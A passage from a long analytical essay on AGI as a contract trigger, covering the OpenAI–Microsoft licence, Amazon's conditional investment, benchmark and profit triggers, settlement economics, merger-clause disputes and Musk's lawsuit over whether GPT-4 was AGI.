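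All of these people can enforce parts of the mission, but mostly through duties that apply to any AI model. *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose*, a Tech Policy Press article, had urged OpenAI to explain in the corporation's certificate what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. A defender of broad missions could reply that such an explanation would soon be out of date. OpenAI could still have named someone to interpret the mission and required them to publish their reasons, without fixing the meaning of AGI in advance.

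### "Welcome to the AGI era"

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

The trigger may have kept OpenAI's executives from talking like this before. If Brockman had welcomed reporters to the AGI era while the October 2025 terms were in force, Microsoft could reasonably have asked whether that counted as a declaration of AGI. By September 2026 he could say it without risking any known payment or licence, and when asked if OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he mentioned himself that the trigger was gone.

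The timing supports this only weakly. At the Musk trial, with the new Microsoft terms already announced, Brockman still put progress towards AGI at 80 percent. He had other reasons for caution in court, and Astra hadn't been released yet. A more capable model could explain his change of tone even if the contract had no effect.

Brockman also told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had written something similar in March 2025, when the trigger was still in force and the company had an obvious interest in playing down any single moment of arrival, or at least in keeping its options open. Brockman repeated the view after that interest had gone, so he probably believes it.

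Siegler prefers the other reading, that AGI has become a marketing term and OpenAI saw no downside in using it. A product launch was a convenient time to announce a new era. The press also did not hold the company to the Charter's wording. Fortune reported that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that can do "all" economically valuable work at least as well as people. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gave the definition as systems "generally smarter than humans". A model could meet one definition but not the other, so readers of the two articles were given different claims to judge.

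Both readings could be true, and the evidence doesn't distinguish well between them. Ending the trigger removed a legal reason for caution, but that doesn't explain why Brockman wanted to use the word at a launch. Marketing could explain it, although he may also have been sincere.

People who think AGI always belonged in a mission statement see its removal from the contract as an improvement. OpenAI no longer had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had no reason to dispute such a declaration. Brockman could give an honest opinion about a fuzzy concept, and the public could accept or reject it.

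OpenAI's mission once gave the term "AGI" practical consequences. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", but the 2025 restructuring ended that arrangement. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, his announcement gave nobody at OpenAI a new duty to humanity. Siegler called it flippant, and such criticism was about the only enforcement the definition received.

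## The case for measurable triggers

If Microsoft's licence had been set to end on a fixed date, or when OpenAI's revenue reached a fixed sum, Brockman's opinion of GPT-6 Astra would not have affected it. People who favour measurable triggers would say that the licence should never have depended on anyone's opinion of a new model.

### Why an imperfect measure might be enough

The best argument for measurable triggers is that a contract only has to settle who owes what to whom, which it can do without defining intelligence. Investors in a catastrophe bond tied to wind speed know that a storm can exceed the agreed speed and do little damage, or flood a city at a lower speed. They buy the bond anyway because they can estimate both risks beforehand and adjust the price. Microsoft could hardly have estimated how OpenAI's board would vote, in some future year, on whether the company had achieved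 AGI.

An exact test also removes most of the bargaining power a party gains by threatening to declare that advanced AI has been achieved, at least while everyone can see that the system fails the test.

The parties can even allow for the test being wrong. Suppose a system has just reached some score, and *p* is the chance that it really is what the parties had in mind. Ending the licence now costs *E* if it isn't, and continuing the licence costs *L* if it is. Ending is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *E*, which is the same as

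*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*).

If ending too early is three times as bad as ending too late, the parties should choose a score that makes them at least 75 percent sure the AI is advanced enough. They don't need a perfect definition to do this, as long as high scores go with high ability.

The trouble is that once a lot of money depends on a number, somebody has a reason to move the number without changing the ability behind it. The usual candidates differ in how easily a party can do that:

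| Trigger | What it measures | Who could manipulate it | How it fires too early | How it fires too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Income minus costs | The developer, and any supplier that sets its costs | Many ordinary products sell well | Competition keeps the price of AGI low |
| Computing power | What goes into a model | The developer, by dividing up the work | A huge model turns out to be mediocre | A better method needs much less computing |
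| Benchmark score | Performance on chosen tasks | The developer, and whoever picks the test conditions | The skill doesn't carry over to real jobs | The test conditions hide what the model can do |
| Calendar date | Time | Nobody, though either side can stall | The technology is slower than expected | The technology is faster than expected |
| Public listing | Whether the company has sold shares on an exchange | The company | Investors are keen on an unfinished technology | The company stays private |

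### Profit and the $100 billion test

The $100 billion condition reported for the 2023 agreement was a poor measure of AGI, though it was a good measure of whether OpenAI could pay its early investors everything they were due.

Suppose OpenAI had 20 products, such as a coding assistant, a translation service and a shopping tool, and each made a profit of $1 billion a year. Together they would make $100 billion in five years, though none did more than a small part of anyone's job.

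Suppose OpenAI built a system that did most paid work better than people and provided customers with $2 trillion worth of work a year. If three competitors had similar systems, OpenAI might be able to charge only $50 billion a year, and running the system might cost $45 billion. At $5 billion a year, the profits would take 20 years to reach $100 billion. The reported condition required only the ability to generate the profits, but an honest forecast of them would be just as low.

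Profit is also fairly easy to change. OpenAI could have raised it by cutting research, or lowered it by hiring more researchers. Microsoft had some influence too, because it sold OpenAI most of its computing power and higher prices would have reduced OpenAI's profit.

Profit is a much better trigger in the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. An AI company that adopted it would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. A company that built AGI but earned little from it would owe little. This suits the proposal because its purpose is to share profit, though it would be a flaw in a test for AGI.

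The proposal also avoids an all-or-nothing trigger by having the company give a larger share as its profits grow. Suppose a company owed 1 percent of its annual profits above $100 billion. Hiding $1 billion when it was close to that line would save it at most $10 million. Under the 2023 condition, the same $1 billion could have decided whether Microsoft kept its licence. The company might still shift very large profits to an affiliate, so someone would have to check its accounts, but small errors would matter much less.

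### Computing power

Computing power is harder to fake, since it takes chips and electricity that a supplier can meter. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts' worth of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Gigawatts measure electricity, and GeekWire describes them as a proxy for the scale of the computing. This proxy is good enough for a supply contract, where the customer is buying computing, although newer chips will do more with the same electricity.

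Computing power is a much weaker proxy for AGI, because it measures what a developer puts into a model and not what the model can do. A developer could stay under a limit by training a model in stages and counting each one separately, or by teaching a small model to copy the answers of a large one. Even if nobody cheats, a limit that looks strict on signing can become meaningless once researchers find a method that needs a tenth of the computing power. Negotiators can make better use of computing power as a warning that someone should examine a model more closely.

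### How quickly a benchmark dates

A benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a score, comes closer to measuring ability itself. In March 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs reasoning tests, launched ARC-AGI-3. Its tasks are small game-like worlds without instructions, so a player has to explore each one to work out the goal. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1 percent.

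In March, a negotiator might have thought that a score of 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 was a long way off. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 percent on an adapted setup and 62.7 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, got a verified 100 percent on the adapted setup and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

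A contract that ended a licence at "90 percent on ARC-AGI-3" would either have ended it in September or not have ended it yet, depending on the setup, which is the software that connects a model to the test. The standard setup is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long.

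Both sides in a dispute would have a reasonable argument. The party wanting to keep its licence would say that only a common setup tests the model rather than the software around it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives this party its best evidence. Astra scored 96.7 percent on the adapted setup with reasoning turned off, about 34 points more than on the standard setup with reasoning at maximum.

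The other party would reply that a person doesn't forget their train of thought after every move, so a fair test shouldn't make a model forget either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued in July that the official conditions understated what the company's previous model could do. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under those conditions, but OpenAI's model solved all six with the company's own setup. The 2019 contract also defined AGI as a "system", and this party could argue that the system includes the software around a model.

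ARC Prize reports the two setups separately, saying they "answer different evaluation questions," and has not chosen between them. But OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the 99.9 percent score as proof that Astra had "saturated" the benchmark. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had put that figure next to the previous model's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard setup. Reporters with no stake in the answer mixed up the two numbers, so lawyers would surely fight over them if billions of dollars depended on the result.

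The adapted run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A trigger based on the computing used during the test would have ranked the weaker performance higher.

Replacing an old benchmark with a newer one only postpones the problem. When ARC Prize reported on its 2025 contest, the best commercial model had scored 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of its benchmark. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 percent, according to the results Mowshowitz quotes. That rise took about a year, and an AI licence can easily last ten years.

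### Astra's many results

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, joined Brockman in saying that AGI had arrived. A few days later AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. It found no generally accepted test and noted that neither man had named a definition.

If a contract defined AGI as a score of 90 percent on a single benchmark, whether Astra qualified would depend on which benchmark the contract named. Astra would have passed on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored 97.6 percent. It would have failed on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer (72.6 percent), and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields (57.2 percent with tools). Its lowest score was 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, less than half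 of what the contract would require.

Older proposals differ even more. Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can converse like a person, and AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for that test. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee, which a program without a body can't attempt. Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures how many ordinary human jobs a machine can do, is closest to the definition in OpenAI's Charter. It is also among the most expensive to run, because somebody would have to try the machine in all those jobs.

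To avoid depending on one skill, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and proposed treating success at eight as strong evidence of generality. This test is harder to game than a single benchmark, but the pass mark is still a judgment call. A model that managed seven would fail, even if the three tasks it missed had little economic value.

ARC Prize, which designed ARC-AGI-3, warns that a perfect score on the test shouldn't count as proof of AGI, according to AGI Society. A contract that treated a perfect score as proof of AGI would use the test for something its designers say it can't do.

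Even a perfect test would need a rule about which systems' results count. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in the same month that it launched Astra. But a stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what several systems achieved together. The proof might count under the Charter, which uses the plural "systems", but not in Astra's favour under the 2019 contract, which uses the singular "system".

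### Amazon's $35 billion

In February 2026 Amazon and OpenAI tied a very large payment to two events. Anyone who reads the news could check whether one of them had happened, but the other remains secret.

Two days before Amazon and OpenAI announced their deal, Sharma relayed a report by The Information on the terms under negotiation (*Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*). Amazon would invest $15 billion at the start and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. On 27 February, Amazon announced the same two sums, with the second to follow "when certain conditions are met".

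Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to American regulators, gave the conditions for its obligation to invest in OpenAI as OpenAI "meeting specified milestones" or listing its shares in the United States. Amazon could also choose to buy some or all of the shares earlier. The obligation would end if Amazon had not invested the full amount by 31 December 2028.

The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), gives the sum as $34,999,999,447.98. It calls the milestone a "Mandatory Funding Event", but Amazon blacked out the definition in the public copy. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and Amazon then had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. The public text mentions no expert panel. If the companies disagreed, either could go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where a judge would decide without a jury.

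On the morning of the announcement, CNBC (2026) asked Altman whether any of the new deals had terms that depended on AGI. He said that the Microsoft agreement had such a term, but that OpenAI was not doing new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached". This left room for an AGI clause in Amazon's deal, although GeekWire took it to mean there was none. If the hidden milestone was AGI, reaching it would have started Amazon's payment rather than stopped the deal, so Altman's answer could still have been true. The Financial Times later also identified the milestone as AGI, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026).

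Amazon invested the full $35 billion without waiting for either event. In a filing on 31 July, it disclosed that it had invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. Amazon gave no reason, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had met neither condition, according to 张's summary in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*.

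Anyone can confirm that OpenAI had not listed its shares. On the milestone, outsiders mostly have to trust the Financial Times, though Amazon's filings offer some support. Meeting the milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, but Amazon bought only some of them in the second quarter. That first purchase was therefore probably voluntary, though the contract also allowed a partial purchase if the law prevented a full one. The filings are less helpful on the final $21.3 billion, because they are consistent with either a voluntary purchase or a triggered one.

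Amazon's reason for paying early is unclear. The contract fixed the price at about $688 a share, so Amazon could have kept both its cash and the right to buy at that price later. According to 张's summary, Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its Microsoft contract in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over the Amazon deal, and the new terms allowed Amazon to supply OpenAI with cloud services. If that account is right, the renegotiation mattered more to Amazon than AGI or a listing. OpenAI had also promised to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, which gave Amazon a reason to keep OpenAI well funded.

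The early payment may have spared both companies an argument. OpenAI launched Astra about a month later. If the milestone was AGI and Amazon had still owed the money, up to $35 billion for OpenAI would have depended on Brockman's phrase "AGI era". Amazon might not have resisted very hard, because a real AGI would presumably have made OpenAI worth much more, and Amazon would have been glad to buy shares at February's price. It would have had a reason to fight only if it thought OpenAI hadn't really reached the milestone or the shares weren't worth the price.

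### Secret is not the same as vague

Calcbench called AGI "ripe for interpretation", which is true of the term. But the reports give only a label for the milestone, and the contract's definition is redacted. That definition may be precise, such as a certain revenue, a score on a named test, or a decision by a named person. It could also be as loose as the one in the Charter.

Secrecy and vagueness harm different people. The Charter's definition is public but so vague that nobody can be sure how it applies. The computing-power thresholds in Microsoft's October 2025 agreement are exact, but OpenAI hasn't published them. The two companies know the numbers and could show them to a judge. A secret, exact term can work well for the parties while leaving everyone else uninformed. Amazon's shareholders, for instance, couldn't estimate when the $35 billion would fall due, and the public couldn't tell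 whether OpenAI had an incentive to announce AGI.

Amazon withheld the definition, saying it was "not material" and of a kind the company treats as confidential, so better drafting would not have helped those outsiders. Publication would not have helped Microsoft in 2019.

### Combining triggers

Few large contracts rely on one trigger, and the word that joins two of them matters a good deal. Suppose that each of two tests wrongly passes 10 percent of systems that aren't AGI and wrongly fails 20 percent of those that are, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

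| Rule | Passes a system that isn't AGI | Fails a system that is |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 10% | 20% |
| Either test is enough | 19% | 4% |
| Both tests are necessary | 1% | 36% |

The reported 2023 terms with Microsoft required a system to outperform people *and* be able to earn the money, which protected Microsoft from losing its licence too early. The Amazon contract joined its conditions with "or", which gave OpenAI two ways to get paid. In practice, combining tests helps less than the table suggests because their errors would be related. A developer that trains hard for one test often does better on the other.

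Drafters can also combine a measure with a standard. For example, a licence might end when a system has reached a minimum score on several benchmarks and independent experts find that it outperforms people at most valuable work. The licence would end by the close of 2032 even if this had not happened. The minimum score would stop a developer from making a claim for an obviously weak system, and the experts could reject a system that had learned only to do well on the tests. Letting the experts choose the benchmarks each year would keep the tests from going out of date, but the parties would have to trust them to choose the tests and their setup fairly. The final date limits what either party can lose if the experts never agree.

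A listing doesn't measure how capable a model is, but it suits an investor who mainly wants a chance to sell. Even this trigger is less simple than it sounds. Amazon's notice to regulators refers to OpenAI completing a listing, but the contract makes payment due four weeks after OpenAI gives notice of one, or five business days after it publicly files the paperwork, whichever is later. If OpenAI had then cancelled the listing, Amazon might already have paid. The contract is exact to the cent, but before a listing, Amazon's duty to buy also depended on OpenAI's statements about its business being true, apart from errors too small to have a "Material Adverse Effect", one of the vaguest phrases in corporate law.

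Final dates have their own weakness, because people can wait for them to pass. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030 if no panel had verified AGI by then. OpenAI researchers who made an important discovery in November 2030 would have had a good reason to wait until January to write it up.

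## Why disputes over vague terms tend to end in renegotiation

Microsoft and OpenAI argued for much of 2025 about the future of their contract, then rewrote it twice in six months without suing each other. People who think vague terms save money or give one side bargaining power would have expected a new deal. Those who favour measurable triggers had more reason to expect a lawsuit, because they doubt that anyone can determine what vague terms mean.

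### Why a deal usually beats a trial

Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI under the October 2025 terms, persuaded the expert panel and stopped sharing its revenue, and Microsoft had sued for four years of payments. At the estimated 2025 rate of about $4 billion a year, those payments would total about $16 billion. If a trial cost each company $100 million and both gave Microsoft a 60 percent chance of winning, Microsoft could expect to gain $9.5 billion after costs, and OpenAI could expect to lose $9.7 billion. Any settlement between those two sums would leave both companies better off than a trial.

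But the companies might disagree about Microsoft's chances. Call Microsoft's own estimate *m* and OpenAI's estimate *o*, and write *C* for the two companies' combined costs and *J* for the amount at stake. They can settle only if

*m* − *o* ≤ *C* / *J*.

The threshold here is $200 million divided by $16 billion, or 1.25 percentage points. If Microsoft thought it had a 62 percent chance of winning and OpenAI put Microsoft's chance at 60 percent, the gap would be 2 points, so no payment would satisfy both.

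The heads of the two companies were probably further apart than that. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed, according to Reuters. Nadella had dismissed AGI milestones that year as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real test would be the world economy growing at 10 percent. Neither man was forecasting how a judge or a panel would rule, but it is hard to believe their forecasts would have been the same.

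The two companies probably stayed out of court because legal fees would have been the smallest cost of a trial. A trial would also have delayed OpenAI's plans, worried both companies' customers and made confidential terms public. If all this cost each company $2 billion, they could settle even if their estimates were 25 percentage points apart. OpenAI also had to meet a year-end financing deadline in 2025, so delay alone might have cost it more than $2 billion.

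Private information can block a settlement even when neither side is too optimistic. Suppose Microsoft would have a 90 percent chance of winning at trial if OpenAI's system was weak and a 30 percent chance if it was strong. Suppose also that only OpenAI knew which it was, and that Microsoft thought the two equally likely. With legal costs back at $100 million each, OpenAI would pay up to $14.5 billion to avoid a trial over a weak system but only $4.9 billion over a strong one. Microsoft could demand $4.9 billion and be sure of getting it. If it demanded $14.5 billion, it would get that half the time and otherwise go to court expecting $4.7 billion, for an average of $9.6 billion. Microsoft would therefore make the higher demand, and half of these disputes would go to trial even though both companies would have been better off settling.

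### What each side feels entitled to

*Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) drops an assumption found in most economic models of incomplete contracts, that parties who know the same facts will renegotiate until nothing of value goes to waste. The paper distinguishes performance to the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from performance in its spirit, which a court can't. A judge can tell whether a wedding caterer served food, but not whether she took trouble over the cake. People willingly perform in the spirit of a contract when they feel they are getting what they are entitled to. When they don't, they hold back some of that performance, which Hart and Moore call "shading".

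A contract shapes what the parties feel entitled to. Nobody feels cheated by getting the only outcome the contract allows, but when it allows several, each side tends to feel entitled to the one it likes best, partly because people exaggerate their own contribution to a joint project.

Suppose a partnership is worth 100 and a loosely worded contract could give Microsoft anything from 40 to 60, with the rest going to OpenAI. Each company thinks it deserves 60. If they split the money evenly, each feels short by 10. If Microsoft gets 55, it feels short by 5 and OpenAI by 15. The grievances add up to 20 wherever they settle within the range. If each unit of grievance leads the aggrieved side to do half a unit of damage, the partnership loses

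0.5 × 20 = 10.

A contract that fixed the split in advance would avoid this loss, but it couldn't adapt to events.

A renegotiation can therefore end in agreement and still leave the parties less willing to cooperate. A merging company and its buyer only have to work together until the deal closes, but Microsoft and OpenAI had to do so for years after renegotiating, and each had many chances to be unhelpful. OpenAI's employees complained that Microsoft was slow to supply computing power, but shading and an ordinary shortage of chips would look the same from the outside.

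Hart and Moore admitted that their behavioural assumptions were strong and that no existing experiment supported exactly what they had done. Hart then ran an experiment with Fehr and Zehnder. *Contracts as Reference Points: Experimental Evidence* found significant shading under flexible contracts and much less under rigid ones. This supports the mechanism, though people trading in an experiment have far less at stake than two companies with large legal teams.

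The theory also predicts that people will fix the terms they disagree about most sharply, such as price, and leave open those where their interests are closer, such as exactly what the seller will supply. A trigger that could end billions of dollars in payments is close to a price term, so on this theory the AGI clause should have fixed it rather than left it open.

### Repriced and cancelled mergers

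Mergers offer far more cases. Denis and Macias (*Material Adverse Change Clauses and Acquisition Dynamics*, 2013) found that material adverse events were the underlying cause of 69 percent of terminated acquisitions and 80 percent of renegotiated ones. Their data covered 1998 to 2005, and about 9 percent of the deals had such an event, according to Quinn (*Mergers, MACs, and COVID-19*, 2021). The resulting price cuts averaged 15 percent.

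The 80 percent is a share of renegotiated deals, not of adverse events. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 deals, 90 might suffer an adverse event and 50 might be renegotiated. Forty of the renegotiations would trace back to an adverse event, while the other 50 adverse events would have ended with the buyer paying in full or walking away. The figures therefore show that adverse events lie behind most renegotiations, but not how often an adverse event leads to one.

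Denis and Macias also compared clauses that excluded many kinds of event, such as a general recession, with clauses that excluded few. When a clause had few exclusions, the target's shares traded further below the offer price while the deal was pending, which suggests that investors were less sure of getting that price. Buyers had also offered higher premiums in those deals, which fits the idea that buyers pay more up front for a clause that makes it easier to withdraw.

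Some lawyers value the clause for the bargaining it allows. Quinn quotes the legal scholar Eric Talley, who heard from practitioners that one of its main purposes was "to provide a backdrop for possible deal restructuring". A former chief justice of Delaware's supreme court calls such terms "renegotiation clauses". In ThinkSet's *Beyond Cyber Fine Print in M&A Negotiation*, Macias said that most of them give a party leverage over the price rather than leading to abandoned deals.

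Quinn thinks this view is out of date and cites the pandemic as evidence. In the spring of 2020 many businesses that had agreed to be bought lost much of their value, but he counts only three deals repriced and four cancelled in response to COVID-19. He attributes this to a change in drafting. The clauses in Denis and Macias's data had an average of four exclusions, whereas those in a 2019 survey of large deals had more than fourteen. Lawyers had kept the vague words "material adverse effect" but added precise exceptions. Buyers who complained about the pandemic were therefore likely to lose in court, so sellers could ignore them.

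The two periods are hard to compare, because one study covers every kind of trouble over eight years and the other covers a single shock. But the deals that did change in 2020 suggest that Quinn is at least partly right. In February 2020, the private equity firm Advent agreed to buy Forescout, a technology company, for $33 a share. Advent then stalled, and in May Forescout asked a court to order it to complete the purchase. On 15 July, about two weeks before the trial was due to start, the two sides agreed to cut the price by 12 percent, to $29.

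The contract expressly excluded pandemics, but not trouble inside the seller's own business. Advent had received an email from a Forescout employee alleging accounting improprieties, and Quinn concludes that this made Advent's threat to leave believable. The exact wording of the clause dealt with the pandemic, so the parties bargained over what the vague wording might cover.

Two larger disputes of 2020 also ended in a revised price before any court interpreted the clause. The luxury group LVMH and the jeweller Tiffany, which had sued each other, settled in October at $15.8 billion, according to Law360's *How COVID Has Reshaped M&A Agreements*. Simon, a shopping mall owner, paid roughly $3 billion for its rival Taubman after first agreeing to pay $3.6 billion. Law360 noted that the settlement left the meaning of such clauses in a pandemic unresolved. When companies settle privately, the next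 companies to dispute such a clause have about as much uncertainty to bargain over.

Some disputes end without a new price. Sycamore, another private equity firm, had agreed to pay about $525 million for 55 percent of the lingerie chain Victoria's Secret. *Deals in the Time of Pandemic* recounts that Sycamore and the seller sued each other after the chain closed nearly all its shops, then called off the deal within two weeks without a penalty. The seller had refused to renegotiate. In a dispute over a hotel deal that went to judgment, the court ruled that the buyer did not have to complete the purchase.

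In the Victoria's Secret and hotel cases, the buyers got furthest with a different term, the seller's promise to keep running its business in the ordinary way. Even a small breach of a side promise can save a buyer a lot of money. When the software company Anaplan issued more incentive shares than its merger agreement allowed, its buyer, Thoma Bravo, used the breach to cut the price by $400 million, according to Financier Worldwide's *Deal certainty in M&A agreements*. Anaplan accepted the lower price rather than risk a lawsuit. A party seeking leverage will use whichever term gives it the best case, which may not be the vaguest.

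### Agreement inside each company

These explanations treat each company as a single person with a plan. For *Collaborative Intent*, Hwang (2022) interviewed two dozen people who lead their companies' negotiations, in industries from technology to hospitality. Most described having to satisfy several groups within the company, including the accountants, the engineers, the human resources department and whoever will do the work. Sometimes the only wording they can all accept is vague. One general counsel told her that when colleagues couldn't agree on a term, they would choose to leave it open.

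Others wanted vague terms to make their own obligations easier to meet. The general counsel of a business that owns car dealerships qualified a promise to service government vehicles in three days by adding "subject to parts availability and factors beyond our control". Hwang connects this to Hart and Moore's distinction, since looser wording makes it easier to meet the letter of a contract without doing everything the customer hoped for.

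Her interviews were about complex deals in general, not material adverse change clauses, so they can't show why lawyers keep the word "material". She found interviewees through earlier ones, who may have introduced her to people with similar experiences. Her interviewees also said that chief executives are more involved in the largest deals. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was surely one of those, so a committee's compromise is a less likely explanation for the AGI clause than for a promise about car repairs.

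In 2019, some people at OpenAI had joined it as a charity, while others had to find the money for its computers. Both groups had already accepted the Charter's definition of AGI, which may be partly why it went into the contract with Microsoft. If so, any later change had to be acceptable to both groups and to the new investors. Internal disagreement can therefore delay a settlement that would make both companies richer.

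### Four predictions and two new agreements

Nobody wrote the four views of vague terms as forecasts, but each implies something about how the AGI clause should have ended:

| View | Would OpenAI declare AGI? | When would the terms change? | What would replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague terms save both sides money | No, the companies would redraft first | When a dispute began to look likely | A better definition, based on newer knowledge |
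| Vague terms favour whoever decides | It would hint at it and rarely do it | When one company needed something from the other | Terms that reward OpenAI for giving up its power |
| The definitions state a mission | Only if its board sincerely believed it | At no particular time | Nothing in the contract, with AGI kept as a mission |
| Triggers should be measurable | Perhaps, followed by a fight over the meaning | After a costly quarrel | A date, a sum of money or a test |

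OpenAI never declared AGI under the contract, which fits the first two views best. While a version of the clause was in force, Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had built AGI, and no known step towards a formal declaration followed. This fits the third view less well. He may have had a looser definition in mind, and a chief executive's remark isn't a company decision. But if the board had been waiting for a sincere belief that AGI had arrived, this was an obvious time to investigate. The remark also weakens the idea that the trigger kept OpenAI's executives from using the term in public.

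The timing favours the bargaining view. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure when the two companies reached their October 2025 agreement, and the April 2026 amendment came two months after OpenAI's deal with Amazon. Neither followed a model widely accepted as AGI. The timing could also fit the view that parties save effort by leaving a term vague until a dispute looks likely, as one began to in 2025, when reporters were describing plans to declare AGI on the basis of a coding agent. Both explanations could be right, because a threat to declare AGI can make a dispute more likely.

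Advocates of measurable triggers were closest to right about what replaced the clause. If the companies had only been waiting to learn more, they should eventually have written a better definition. Instead, they added a panel, said in February 2026 that the definition was unchanged, and then tied the payments to a final year and a cap. This outcome also fits Hart and Moore's theory, since the companies settled the payment terms and stopped letting them depend on an argument about technology. The word "AGI" remained in OpenAI's mission, as the third view implied it would.

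It is harder to tell whether OpenAI received anything for giving up its power. The April amendment let it sell its products through any cloud provider, but Foley points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so Microsoft may only have been approving what was happening anyway.

The Reuters commentary that reported Altman's remark appeared after the February funding round and called a contractual dispute over AGI "almost inevitable". It argued, reasonably, that OpenAI had an incentive to seek a finding of AGI, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and the finding would have ended its payments to Microsoft. By the end of April the companies had removed that incentive. The forecast was wrong if "dispute" means a lawsuit, but if the word includes threats and hard bargaining, the dispute had already happened in 2025. The same commentary suggests that it went no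 further because both companies stood to lose from drawing it out.

The closest Microsoft and OpenAI are known to have come to court in 2026 was over OpenAI's deal with Amazon. Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal, in Foley's words, but took no legal action. The deal made Amazon the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, so the dispute was probably about Azure's exclusive rights, not AGI. As in the merger cases, a threat over one contract term was followed by a new agreement on many.

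It is hard to say how much the vague definition mattered, because the two agreements also covered OpenAI's corporate structure and its cloud business. Analysts quoted by Foley explained the 2026 amendment without mentioning AGI. One thought it would help to distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking in its customers, and another pointed to a general move towards using several suppliers. The companies have not published the full terms or their negotiating drafts, which might show what each asked for in return for dropping the clause.

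It is also a single case, whereas researchers can compare hundreds of mergers. Amazon's conditional investment in OpenAI might have been a second case, but Amazon paid in full before the two companies had to agree on whether OpenAI had reached the secret milestone.

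## How a court or expert panel would decide whether AGI exists

Elon Musk, unlike Microsoft and OpenAI, asked a judge to decide whether AGI existed. On 29 February 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court. In his complaint, *Musk v. Altman* (2024), he requested a ruling that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He requested the same ruling for Q*, a secret OpenAI project that Reuters had reported on, and for other models still in development.

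### What became of Musk's request

Musk's lawyers relied largely on exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam and in the 99th on the verbal part of a graduate school entrance test, and it had scored 77 percent on an exam for advanced sommeliers. The lawyers also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

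The complaint's evidence was weak under OpenAI's definition. It argued that GPT-4 was better than humans at "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", but the definition requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and a wide variety can be much less than most. Passing the bar exam also doesn't show that a system can practise law. And GPT-4 did little unless a person told it what to do, so it was hardly "highly autonomous".

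Musk also faced two legal obstacles. He wasn't a party to Microsoft's licence, and by his own account OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI. He tried to get around the second by arguing that the directors who joined after Altman's return in 2023 lacked expertise in AI and had every reason to put off a decision, so AGI would "always be a day away". He had a point about the incentives, because Microsoft benefited from any delay and the members of the public who might lose from it had no rights under the contract.

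Musk dropped the case in June 2024, one day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The Decoder's *Musk's new lawsuit against OpenAI argues Microsoft contract is invalid* (2024) reported that he sued again in August, in federal court, and raised the AGI question again. He asked the court to declare Microsoft's licence void. Failing that, he asked it to rule that GPT-4, GPT-4T and GPT-4o were AGI, according to a passage reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*.

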